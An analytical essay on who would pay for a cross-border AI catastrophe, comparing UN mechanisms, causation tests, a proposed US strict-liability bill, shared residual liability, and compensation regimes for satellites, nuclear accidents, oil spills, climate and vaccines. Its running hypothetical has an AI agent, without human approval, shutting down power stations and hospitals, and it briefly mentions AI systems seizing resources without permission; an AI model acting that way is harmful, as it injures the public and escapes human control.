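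The Council may still have the power despite that record. In its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice noted that the Council had often addressed demands to parties other than states. But in Iraq's case, the Council only had to affirm an existing duty to compensate. International law imposes few duties directly on companies, and hardly any that would make a developer pay for a foreign blackout. The Council would therefore have to create the developer's liability, which is much harder to defend than affirming an existing duty.

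Enforcement would also depend on the developer's home state. The Council can oblige all UN members to seize a company's assets, as it did with the proceeds of Iraqi oil. Most of an American developer's assets would presumably be in the United States, whose vote the resolution would need to pass.

### What UN bodies could investigate

The UN's new AI bodies have no power to investigate an accident, demand a developer's records or decide who was responsible. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise existing research on AI's risks and benefits, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others to exchange views. Both mandates cover only non-military AI.

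Stauffacher would like the panel to review the threshold at which binding rules apply to a model, and the dialogue to host negotiations on those rules. These roles would be larger than the bodies' current ones, but neither involves investigating a particular event. The panel could still be useful after a catastrophe, for instance by summarising what researchers know about how agents misbehave, but it could not establish which agent had shut down a hospital in Nairobi.

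Older UN bodies such as the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council have more scope, because they can set up inquiries. In 2016, despite Russia's opposition, the Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. A similar body could preserve records from Poland, Morocco and Kenya, but it could not force a company in California or Singapore to hand over its logs.

Only the Security Council could require every state to cooperate with an inquiry into an AI catastrophe. In 2005, it used Chapter VII to require Syria to cooperate with the international inquiry into the assassination of Rafik Hariri, the former Lebanese prime minister. A similar resolution could order governments to obtain records from AI developers. It might pass more easily than a finding of liability because it would not accuse anyone, but a permanent member that feared the inquiry's result could still veto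 it.

### When a finding is conceivable

The Security Council could still make a finding of responsibility after some AI catastrophes. For example, investigators might discover that the army of a state without a veto had rented the servers in Singapore and ordered the attack. Under Article 4, the army's conduct would be attributed to the state, and attacking hospitals and power stations abroad would almost certainly be unlawful. The AI system would matter mainly as the weapon. The American and Chinese governments would have less reason to protect their developers, and the developers would have a good reason to release logs showing that someone else gave the orders.

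The attacking state might still have an ally on the Council, as Syria did. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, which the Council had first imposed unanimously. Most of the evidence might also come from foreign intelligence services, which are reluctant to reveal their sources. If the Council took their word for it, it would repeat the mistake it made over the Madrid bombings. Even so, this is the case where the Iraq precedent would be most useful.

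An admission could also settle the facts. AISI showed that such openness is possible when it published its report a week after discovering the July incident and explained its own mistakes. It admitted facts but did not accept a legal duty to compensate anyone. A government facing two million claims would be much more careful about its wording, as Libya was.

The Council may not find a permanent member liable even if that member clearly admits causing the harm. In July 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The United States acknowledged within hours that its ship had fired the missile. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 616, in which it expressed "deep distress" and identified the ship as American, but did not say that the United States owed compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families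 of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

The permanent members might also agree to a finding of liability if the catastrophe had hurt all of them, but they would probably find it easier to agree on payments without one. If the blackout had reached Chicago and Shanghai, both governments would want to prevent another one and to see their own citizens compensated, but would not necessarily want a ruling on whose model was to blame. A finding has to name someone, and Stauffacher argues that rivals can negotiate safety rules more easily when the rules apply to any system of a given capability, regardless of who built it.

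## Harm with several contributing developers

Even if investigators recovered every log and nobody disputed the facts, it might be wrong to name a single responsible party. An AI system often passes through several companies before reaching a user, and each may help to cause a disaster. A claims body would then have to decide which companies' conduct counted as a cause, whether each company owed the whole loss or only part of it, and who would pay if one went bankrupt. More evidence cannot settle these questions, because they concern how the law should treat facts already known. In the Kuwait claims, Iraq was the only respondent, and it had to pay even for damage done by the forces fighting it.

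In a simpler version of the blackout in Poland, Morocco and Kenya, an American company trains a general-purpose base model that is good at finding security flaws and licenses it to a Canadian company. The Canadian company fine-tunes the model to repair networks, training it further on a smaller set of examples. This also makes the model less likely to refuse requests to hack. A French company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The Portuguese maintenance company then deploys the model as an agent, giving it the passwords to power stations without requiring a person to approve its commands. The agent shuts the stations down while trying to install an update.

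### Where the usual test of causation fails

Lawyers usually decide whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. This but-for test works in this example, where all four companies caused the blackout because each contribution was necessary. Without the base model, no agent would have been skilled enough to take over the stations, and without the fine-tuning, the agent would have refused. The maintenance company could not have run the model if nobody had published it, and the agent could not have reached the stations without passwords.

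The test does not help to divide the loss, though. The blackout required the conduct of all four companies, so a calculation of how much damage each one added gives 100 per cent for each. The test would also be too broad without the limit on remote causes, because it would cover the firm that made the chips, whose products were also necessary for the blackout.

Suppose that two agents, built on models from unrelated developers, send a shutdown command to the same power station in the same second. Either command would have been enough to shut it down. Each developer can truthfully argue that the station would have shut down even without its model, so under the but-for test neither caused the blackout. If one command had arrived a minute earlier, it alone would have caused the shutdown, because the station would already have been off when the other arrived.

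The but-for test can also fail when no contribution is enough alone. Suppose a grid can survive the loss of five substations but not six, and agents from eight developers each take one offline. If any one developer had not contributed, the grid would still have lost seven substations and collapsed, so no developer counts as a cause under the test.

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) describes tests that avoid these results. If each contribution was enough to cause the whole injury, each counts as a cause. If none was enough alone, one test is whether a contribution was a necessary part of some combination that was enough. In the grid example, any six substations are enough but five are not, so all eight developers count as causes. Another test is whether the conduct played more than a minimal part, which is simpler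 but leaves a panel to decide what "minimal" means.

It is easy to put a case in the wrong category, especially when the contributors failed to act. In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people ran out of fuel off Libya, and only 11 were still alive when it washed ashore. Italy and Malta had both received distress signals. Nollkaemper and colleagues treat each state's failure to attempt a rescue as sufficient to cause the deaths, but each failure seems instead to have been necessary, because a rescue by either state would have saved the passengers whatever the other did. The ordinary but-for test therefore covers both failures. It also covers two companies that could each have stopped an AI agent and did not.

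### What states owe when several are at fault

International lawyers have worked out rules for harm caused by several parties, but mainly for states. These rules would apply to an AI catastrophe if several governments had broken their own duties to supervise developers. They would apply to the developers themselves only by analogy.

Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, for example because they acted through a joint agency. The injured state can hold any of them responsible, but it cannot recover more than its total loss. A state that pays may have a claim against the others.

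This does not fit the blackout well, because the four companies did different things, and any failures by their governments to supervise them would also be separate acts. When separate acts cause the same damage, as when several states pollute one river, the International Law Commission would judge each state on its own conduct and obligations. It did not adopt a general rule of joint and several liability, which would let a victim recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. But the result can be much the same, as in the Corfu Channel case, because each state normally owes the full amount unless part of the damage can be separated from the rest.

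In a 1925 case, a tribunal considered looting in the Philippines by the crew of the *Zafiro*, a US Navy supply ship. Filipino insurgents had also taken part, and nobody could determine how much of the damage they had caused. The tribunal held the United States liable for all of it but refused to award interest, because others had caused a considerable part of the damage. This was a rough compromise, but the claimants did not have to prove who had taken what.

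Nauru's claim over phosphate mining shows how states can divide the cost of compensation after one of them settles. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered the island together, but Nauru sued only Australia. In 1992 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) let the case go ahead without deciding whether Australia would owe the whole loss. Australia then settled for the full amount of the claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

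Nollkaemper and colleagues would turn this pattern into a rule. Under their principles, states share responsibility if each has committed a wrongful act and together they have caused an injury that cannot be divided between them. Each then owes full reparation unless its contribution was negligible, and a state that pays can recover from the others. The main reason for full liability is that victims can rarely bring every responsible state before the same court. The drafters also expect the threat of it to encourage partners to agree on their shares in advance. AI developers could set their shares in their licences.

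The exception for negligible contributions could matter greatly in a long chain. A state that gave only minor logistical support to a large military operation might owe a small part of the loss, or nothing. The drafters cite a German case in which a Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE for 0.47 per cent of his costs, its estimated share of global greenhouse gas emissions. An appeal court dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the flood risk to his house was too low, but accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share.

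The principles were written by academics and are not binding. They leave open the possibility that companies share responsibility, but contain no rules for them. Because a contributor shares responsibility only if it has broken an obligation, a government that had regulated its developers properly would owe nothing, however large a part their models had played in the harm.

### Uganda's share of the war in Congo

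The hardest modern case arose from the 1998–2003 war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which involved several foreign armies and many rebel groups. In 2005 the ICJ held Uganda responsible for its part in the war, but the court had no jurisdiction over Rwanda. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), it decided how much Uganda owed.

Congo asked the Court to make Uganda pay for 45 per cent of some of the damage that other states and groups had also helped cause. It based the figure on how much Congolese territory had been under Ugandan influence. The Court found that this approach had "no basis in law or in fact", but added that other causes did not free Uganda from the duty to pay. In the Court's view, one actor must sometimes pay for the whole injury and sometimes the actors should share it, but the judges gave no general test for deciding which applies.

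The Court reversed the burden of proof for Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied, but left it with the claimant elsewhere in Congo. In Ituri, Uganda owed compensation even for harm by rebels and other third parties, unless it could show that its failures as an occupying power had not caused a particular injury. Uganda relied on the ruling that had spared Serbia from paying for its failure to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but the Court rejected the comparison because that case had not involved an occupation.

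A similar presumption could help the victims of an AI catastrophe, because a developer usually knows much more than they do about its model and holds most of the evidence. But a developer that has published its model's weights cannot control how people use them, so it is a poor match for an occupying army. The comparison is somewhat better for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

The problem was clearest in the city of Kisangani, where Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other. Congo claimed for 1,937 injured civilians. The Court considered the number plausible but could not determine what share of the injuries to assign to Uganda. It included them in a single sum for all harm to people, based on the available evidence and on fairness. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion in all. The whole award came to $325 million, according to the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's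 Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*.

A lump sum lets a court compensate victims without inventing a precise percentage. It is less useful to a mass-claims body, which still has to decide how much each person receives. The award also came more than 16 years after the finding of liability, and a court starting with eight developers and no such finding would have a harder task.

### Measuring each contribution

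In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ accepted that having many contributors can make it harder to determine how much harm one state's breach has caused, but it considered that the ordinary rules of state responsibility could deal with this. States seeking reparation must still prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, according to the law firm CMS's *ICJ issues Landmark Advisory Opinion on State Obligations regarding Climate Change*.

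The Court supported its view with an edited quotation from the Congo judgment. It joined the start of the sentence about one actor paying for everything to the end of the sentence about sharing the loss, so the quotation contains only the rule on sharing. This may mean that the judges think sharing is more suitable for climate damage, but one edited quotation is weak evidence that the law has changed.

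Liability is also much easier to divide for emissions than for AI. Scientists can estimate each state's past and present emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide from one country warms the planet as much as a tonne from another. There is no common unit for a base model's capability, a fine-tuner's mistake and a deployer's carelessness. Researchers could rerun the agent with one element changed, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did after the July 2026 incident. But if every element was necessary, changing any one would prevent the whole disaster, so the reruns would not show each company's percentage share. A court would have to use another basis, such as fault or how much control each company had.

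### A model law for American states

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes to spare victims most of this argument. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, published a model bill for US states in July 2026. The bill has no legal force unless a state legislature passes it.

The full text, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would impose strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove that a developer had been careless or that its model was defective. It would apply if an AI model caused any of the following:

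- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The deaths or injuries could come from a single event, or from one developer's models over twelve months. Only frontier developers would be liable. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations and control a general-purpose model capable of such harm. They could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

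All frontier developers in the "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable, except those whose contribution was too remote. A developer that paid could seek money from the others in proportion to their causal contribution. Courts would consider how far each developer's work on the model's capabilities had caused the harm, its part in how the model was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving those weights or models derived from them.

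In the simplified blackout, the American company would probably have to pay. The Portuguese company would be exempt as a deployer. The Canadian company would be liable only if it were itself a frontier developer, and fine-tuning usually takes far less computing power than training a base model. The French company would be exempt if it only distributed other firms' models. The rule for several developers might therefore apply to just one of the four companies, and not to the two that weakened the model's refusals and gave it the passwords.

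The American company could fairly object to paying for their mistakes. The institute argues that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller businesses that have little ability to test or repair a model. The bill also preserves other claims, so victims could still sue the Canadian or Portuguese company for negligence. This only partly answers the objection, because a careless deployer with few assets might have little to fear from a lawsuit, and the bill would give victims a strong reason to sue the developer instead.

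Developers may also argue that liability for other people's uses would discourage them from publishing weights, which many researchers and small firms rely on. Supporters can reply that a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so it should consider the danger before release. The five-year limit is a compromise, but its length has no obvious connection to how long a model stays dangerous.

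The bill does not define causation when two agents shut down the same power station. Many American courts treat each of two sufficient causes as a cause, and that rule would probably apply here. It is less clear whether the two developers would be jointly liable, because the bill makes developers responsible for others in the same chain, and these models come from separate chains. Courts would have to decide under existing state law, and many states have restricted joint and several liability.

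People in Poland, Morocco and Kenya might be able to use such a law, since it would cover any model commercially available in the state that passed it. But American courts sometimes send foreign claimants back to the courts of their own countries, and a judgment against a Chinese developer could be very hard to enforce in China.

### Making other firms cover the shortfall

Joint and several liability helps only if at least one responsible company can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier firm caused a catastrophe and could not afford the damages, all the other frontier firms would have to cover the rest, including those that played no part in it. The proposal is based on the guaranty associations of US states, through which other insurers help pay claims against an insurer that fails.

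Each firm's contribution would depend on how risky it was, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The firms would then have a reason to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. The proposal includes a possible exemption from competition law in case this cooperation looked like a cartel.

A careful firm may think it unfair to pay for a reckless competitor. Friedman answers that less risky firms would owe less, but the suggested formula mostly measures size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, careless one. To reward care, the formula would need a direct measure of safety that regulators could agree on.

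Sharing the cost could also make firms more reckless, since others would pay for part of a disaster. Friedman would normally make the responsible firm spend everything it had before anyone else contributed. Some of this incentive already exists, because firms know they can't pay more than they own, but today victims bear the remaining cost instead of competitors. This reply is convincing as long as the responsible firm pays first. But Friedman would consider exceptions, such as to save a firm close to a major safety breakthrough, and every large developer would have a reason to describe itself that way.

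Even the whole industry might not have enough money to pay for the harm. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. It would also be hard to collect from foreign developers under a national law, so domestic firms might have to cover a foreign competitor's debt with no prospect of help in return.

### Dividing a $100 billion loss

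Suppose a catastrophe causes $100 billion in losses. A court assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the base-model developer, 30 per cent to the fine-tuner and 20 per cent to the publisher of the weights. All three are frontier developers, but the fine-tuner can pay only $10 billion of the $30 billion it owes.

If each company owes only its own share, victims receive $50 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion, or $80 billion in all. A clinic with an award of $1 million would get $800,000 if every claimant received the same proportion of its award.

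Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the full $100 billion from the base-model developer if it has the money. It can then ask the others to contribute, but the fine-tuner's missing $20 billion has to come from the two solvent companies. The model bill does not specify how they should divide that amount. If they split it in proportion to their own shares, five to two, the base-model developer pays about $14.3 billion extra and the publisher about $5.7 billion.

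Shared residual liability would spread the missing $20 billion more widely. Suppose two other frontier firms, Delta and Echo, played no part in the catastrophe. A risk formula assigns 40 per cent of the shortfall to the base-model developer, 20 per cent to the publisher, 25 per cent to Delta and 15 per cent to Echo.

| Payments in billions of dollars | Separate shares | Joint and several liability | Separate shares with residual liability |
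|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | 50 | 64.3 | 58 |
| Fine-tuner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Publisher of the weights | 20 | 25.7 | 24 |
| Delta | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Victims receive | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Victims receive the same amount in the last two columns only because the base-model developer and the publisher can afford more than their own shares. If they could not, joint and several liability would also yield $80 billion. Residual liability could still raise $8 billion from Delta and Echo, and more if the formula required them to cover the rest.

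### What a court must still find

The model bill's main advantage for a mass-claims body is that victims would not have to prove fault or wait for a court to settle the percentages. The split of 50, 30 and 20 would matter only when the developers sought contributions from one another, which could happen years after victims were paid.

Somebody would still have to find that an AI model caused the catastrophe and that the harm reached one of the thresholds, and identify which frontier developers had helped to build or release the model. An American developer could deny that the agents used its model, or argue that a fine-tuner had changed the model so much that the developer's own work was too remote from the harm. Each claimant would also have to prove a loss and connect it to the event.

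Residual liability depends even more on an earlier finding. Friedman leaves the rules for holding the first firm liable to existing law, and accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held that firm liable. Delta and Echo would owe nothing until a court had identified the first firm, established its liability and determined the damages, because nobody could calculate a shortfall before then.

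## Liability rules and funds that need no finding after the event

For some dangerous activities, states have agreed in advance who will pay, so that nobody has to wait for a court to find somebody liable. The payer may be, for example, the state that launches a satellite or the owner of an oil tanker. States have also created funds that pay without anyone accepting liability. Somebody must still establish some facts after each disaster, but usually fewer than a court would need.

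### Falling satellites

The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971) makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. The state has to pay even if it took every precaution, and its liability is not capped. But if one satellite damages another in orbit, the claimant has to prove fault.

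A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. This rule is very unusual in that a state can owe compensation for damage caused by a private company's rocket. Boyle (2011), in *International Law and Liability for Catastrophic Environmental Damage*, found no consensus among states for international liability without fault, and pointed out that states do not generally guarantee the debts of their industries.

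Only governments can bring claims, normally within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. A respondent cannot block it by refusing to appoint a member, because the chairman then decides alone. But the award binds the two states only if they have agreed to be bound. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

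Canada made the first claim after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over the country on 24 January 1978. Radioactive debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some fragments were lethal. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) includes the statement of claim, which lists two Soviet admissions that the debris came from Cosmos 954, one by a delegate at a UN committee and the other by the embassy in a diplomatic note.

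The Soviet Union thus conceded the identification but never accepted liability. In April 1981 it agreed to pay C$3 million in "full and final settlement" of everything connected with the satellite's disintegration. The agreement mentions neither liability nor the convention.

Canada had spent nearly C$14 million on finding and removing the debris, but it claimed only about C$6 million. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that the claim left out what Canada would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. Canada received just under half of its claim, more than three years after the crash. The two governments never set up a claims commission, so nobody ruled on whether the cost of searching for debris counted as damage. Because liability was absolute, Canada did not have to argue about Soviet engineering, but it still had to bargain over the amount.

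### Nuclear accidents

The nuclear conventions place all liability on the operator of the installation, a rule known as channelling. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, victims claim from the operator and do not have to find out who made the valve. The two main treaties are the Paris Convention of 1960, for members of the OECD, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all UN members.

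Revised versions of the Paris Convention and its Brussels supplement took effect on 1 January 2022. The operator of a nuclear installation is liable for at least €700 million, and public funds raise the total to €1.5 billion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The public funds consist of €500 million from the country where the installation is and €300 million from the member states together, according to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

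In the 1950s, Tran explains, American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could cost more than they owned and insurers could not estimate the risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which backed private insurance with a government guarantee. The arrangement made industry's liability predictable and eventually gave victims a defendant that had to pay without proof of fault. When states were drafting the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that channelling would let other negligent companies escape liability.

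The revised Paris Convention no longer excuses an operator from liability after a natural disaster. Article 9 still exempts operators from liability for damage caused by armed conflict, although Tran reads the revision as removing that exemption too. The nuclear treaties also leave out military reactors. For example, the 1997 convention on supplementary compensation covers only installations "used for peaceful purposes", according to the text published by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

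Victims must still prove that the accident caused their losses, which is hard when a cancer appears decades later. They must also live in a country that the relevant treaty covers. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, and it paid no compensation to other countries.

### Oil spills

Shipowners and oil companies share the cost of tanker spills under two treaties of 1992 and a protocol of 2003. The texts are in *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), published by the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental funds that pay much of the compensation. The tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a cap that rises with the ship's size, and must have insurance if the ship is carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil. Victims generally cannot sue the crew, the pilot or the company that chartered the ship.

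When the owner's money runs out, the 1992 Fund pays. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute to the fund, even if it had no link to the spill. More than 420 companies contribute, according to IOPC Funds (2023). An optional Supplementary Fund provides a third layer of compensation.

The treaties set the caps in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit of account that was worth about $1.34 in the 2023 figures. Suppose a tanker of 60,000 gross tons causes 300 million SDRs of damage. The owner's insurer pays up to 39.2 million. The 1992 Fund raises the total to its ceiling of 203 million, so each claimant gets about 68 per cent. If the country also belongs to the Supplementary Fund, whose ceiling is 750 million, every claimant recovers in full.

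The 1992 Fund must pay in some cases where the owner owes nothing, such as a spill caused entirely by a saboteur. It does not pay for damage from war or from a warship. The claimant must prove that the damage came from "one or more ships", according to IOPC Funds' *2019 Claims Manual* (2018), but does not have to prove which ship.

That distinction decided a case in Israel, where tar washed up along the entire Mediterranean coast in February 2021 and about 12,000 volunteers helped to clean it up. Experts hired by the 1992 Fund found that the samples were crude oil from a single source. The area had no crude oil platforms or pipelines, so they concluded that a passing tanker must have dumped it. Israel suspected a tanker called the *Emerald* but had only circumstantial evidence.

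The 1992 Fund's executive committee unanimously agreed to pay, according to IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the July 2021 Sessions* (2021). Several governments asked the director to keep looking for the ship so that the fund could recover its money from the owner. The Israeli government had earlier blamed Iranian environmental terrorism, but the fund's director told Lloyd's List that nobody had established responsibility and that tank washing was the more likely cause. The fund does not pay for damage caused by an act of war, so proof of the Israeli government's theory would have hurt Israel's claim.

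The funds have also handled large numbers of claims. After the tanker *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in February 2023, the 1992 Fund and the shipowner's insurer approved assessments of 38,930 claims and had paid 34,063 of them by November 2025, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025). That is far fewer than the 2.7 million claims against Iraq, but the fund did not have to wait for a Security Council vote.

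### Money for climate damage

For decades, developing countries asked for help with damage from climate change, and rich countries feared that any payment would look like an admission of liability. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation. At the 2022 climate summit in Egypt they agreed to create a fund, and the 2023 decision that put it into operation repeats that such arrangements "do not involve liability or compensation".

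A country that applies to the fund does not have to show whose emissions worsened a storm or a drought. But it has no right to any particular sum, because contributions are voluntary. By late 2025 governments had pledged less than $1 billion, while estimates of the damage run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The first round of grants, which opened in November 2025, offered a total of $250 million, with at most $20 million for each request. The United States had pledged $17.5 million but left the fund's board in March 2025.

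Vulnerable countries kept their legal claims. When they joined the Paris Agreement, several island states declared that they were not renouncing any rights under the law of state responsibility. The International Court of Justice advised in July 2025 that the climate treaties do not displace that law. But the disclaimer resulted in a fund that its contributors can leave almost empty without breaking any obligation.

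### Injuries from Covid vaccines

Covax was an international programme that supplied Covid vaccines to poorer countries. Manufacturers risked lawsuits in dozens of legal systems over vaccines that regulators had authorised quickly, and Tran notes that this could have slowed production or limited supply. Covax required the receiving governments to protect the manufacturers against such claims. In February 2021 the World Health Organization announced a no-fault compensation programme for 92 low- and middle-income countries and territories, which reduced the number of people who would need to sue.

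Donors paid for the programme through a small levy on each dose, and private insurance backed it. People who suffered a permanent impairment, and the families of those who died, could apply without a lawyer. Medical reviewers decided whether the vaccine was the most probable cause, and nobody had to show that the manufacturer had made a mistake.

People who accepted the money gave up their right to sue over the injury. The payment was a lump sum that started from twelve times the country's annual output per person and was adjusted for severity. In a country with an output of $2,000 per person, the starting figure was $24,000. A court in a rich country might have awarded far more, but very few of the people covered could have sued in one. Tran stresses that the scheme also worked in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts.

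Both no-fault schemes still leave some facts to establish, as do the treaties:

| | Trigger | Payer | Cap | Main exclusions | Facts still to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space convention | A space object does damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight | The launching states | None | Launching state's own nationals; foreigners taking part in the launch | Whose object it was, causation, amount |
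| Revised Paris and Brussels conventions | An accident at a civil nuclear installation or in nuclear transport | The operator, then governments | €1.5 billion under the treaties, though a country can provide more | Armed conflict | Which operator, causation, amount |
| Oil conventions | A tanker spills oil | The owner's insurer, then oil receivers | 203 million SDRs, or 750 million in some countries | War; warships | That a tanker was the source, causation, amount |
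| Climate fund | Loss from climate change in a vulnerable developing country | Voluntary donors | The money available | Developed countries | The country's needs and plans |
| Covax programme | Death or permanent impairment after a Covax vaccine | Donors and an insurer | A formula for each person | Temporary harm; vaccines from other sources | Probable cause, severity |

### Who would pay for an AI catastrophe

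Tran compares several of these regimes as models for cross-border harm from AI. Strict liability would suit a system that even its developer may not fully understand. A pooled fund could pay for harm that nobody can trace to one company. Channelling would give victims a single defendant. Tran expects a workable regime to combine these elements, but proposes no specific institution because the political obstacles to any binding regime seem too great.

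The hardest question is which party to channel liability to. A nuclear operator is a large company that controls its own plant, but the company that deploys an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country, with little money and no way to repair the model. Tran concludes that finding the right party in such a fragmented industry may border on the "practically infeasible".

This seems too pessimistic, since a treaty does not need to channel liability to the party most at fault. Tanker owners pay for some accidents they could not have prevented, and the model bill for American states picks the largest developers. The more serious difficulty is that channelling works only if somebody can identify the chosen party. In the first version of the blackout, nobody knows who rented the servers in Singapore, so channelling liability to the deployer would leave some victims with nobody to claim from.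 They would need a fund like the one that paid Israel.

Tran also doubts that governments should pay for such a fund. Vaccines protect everyone, while AI developers are mostly for-profit companies, so public money would cover their losses while they kept the gains. Tran sees a better case for public money where a government has itself promoted or deployed the system. A levy on the industry would avoid most of this objection.

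### Catastrophe bonds

Another proposal would raise the money from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) adapts the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe happened, the company would release the money for compensation and the investors would lose it.

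The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and concludes that a developer would have to pay investors 10 to 14 per cent. Developers whose practices were rated safer by an independent index would pay less. If five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

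Even $500 million, divided among the two million people and businesses that lost something in the hypothetical blackout, would give each only $250, a tenth of the fixed sum for an individual who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait.

AI Frontiers considers three kinds of event that could trigger payment:

- a court awards damages against the developer
- a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission
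- losses attributed to AI across the whole industry pass a set total

The court trigger is accurate but slow, and it depends on a finding of liability that may be unavailable. A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing computing power, would allow faster payment. But such a seizure might hurt no one, and an AI system could cause harm without one, for example by shutting down a hospital. The industry total avoids the question of which company was responsible, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, and a careless developer would share the cost with careful ones. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, such as setting money aside after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability. That would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

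The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how a trigger can delay payment. The World Health Organization declared Covid an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the outbreak did not meet the bonds' conditions on deaths, spread and elapsed time until the end of March. The bonds and related contracts then released about $196 million for the poorest countries. An AI catastrophe that disabled power stations for eleven days would be over long before anyone could apply such a test.

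### Defining an AI incident

Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The OECD's 2024 definition covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, and the EU's AI Act uses the same phrase to define serious incidents. A definition this broad is useful for collecting reports but too broad for paying compensation, because programmers now write so much ordinary software with AI that almost any computer failure might qualify.

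Even the oil treaties have led to such disputes. The 1992 Fund rejected claims over a barge that sank in Lagos in 2009, partly because the barge was not a "ship" as the treaty defines it, according to *The IOPCFunds* (2025), a report by Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers. A Dutch dispute over the *Bow Jubail*, which could carry both oil and chemicals, depended on whether any oil residue was left on board. The courts found that the owner had not proved that the tanks were clean, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025). The fund's member states approved new guidance on the meaning of "ship" in November 2025, published as IOPC Funds' *Guidance for Member States* (2025).

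These disputes concerned borderline cases under a definition that is usually clear. The treaties also cover only the hazard their drafters had in mind. Boyle points out that they do not apply to oil rigs, so they would not have helped Mexico or Cuba if the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill had ruined their coasts.

A treaty on AI could use a narrow trigger, such as an AI agent sending commands without a person's approval and cutting off power, water or hospital care to at least 100,000 people for a day. Investigators could probably prove this from the Portuguese company's logs for the agents on its own servers. They might learn only that commands had left the servers in Singapore, and a team of human hackers could have sent the same ones. Investigators of a cyberattack can rarely rule out people in the way that chemists in Israel could rule out every source except a tanker.

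The alternative is to pay for any very large cyber disruption, whoever or whatever caused it. Investigators could confirm within days that such a disruption had happened. AI developers would object to paying for attacks by human hackers, so other industries or governments would have to contribute too.

If an AI fund excluded acts of war, claimants might also have to prove once again who was behind an attack, or at least that no state was. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, damaged tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, and several refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, almost six years after the attack.

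### Who would certify it

In the oil regime, the fund's experts examine the evidence, a committee of member governments decides whether the treaty applies, and a court can settle any dispute. An AI fund could copy this arrangement, and its experts might come from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, as long as those bodies had played no part in the event. The July 2026 test would have disqualified the UK institute from judging its own case.

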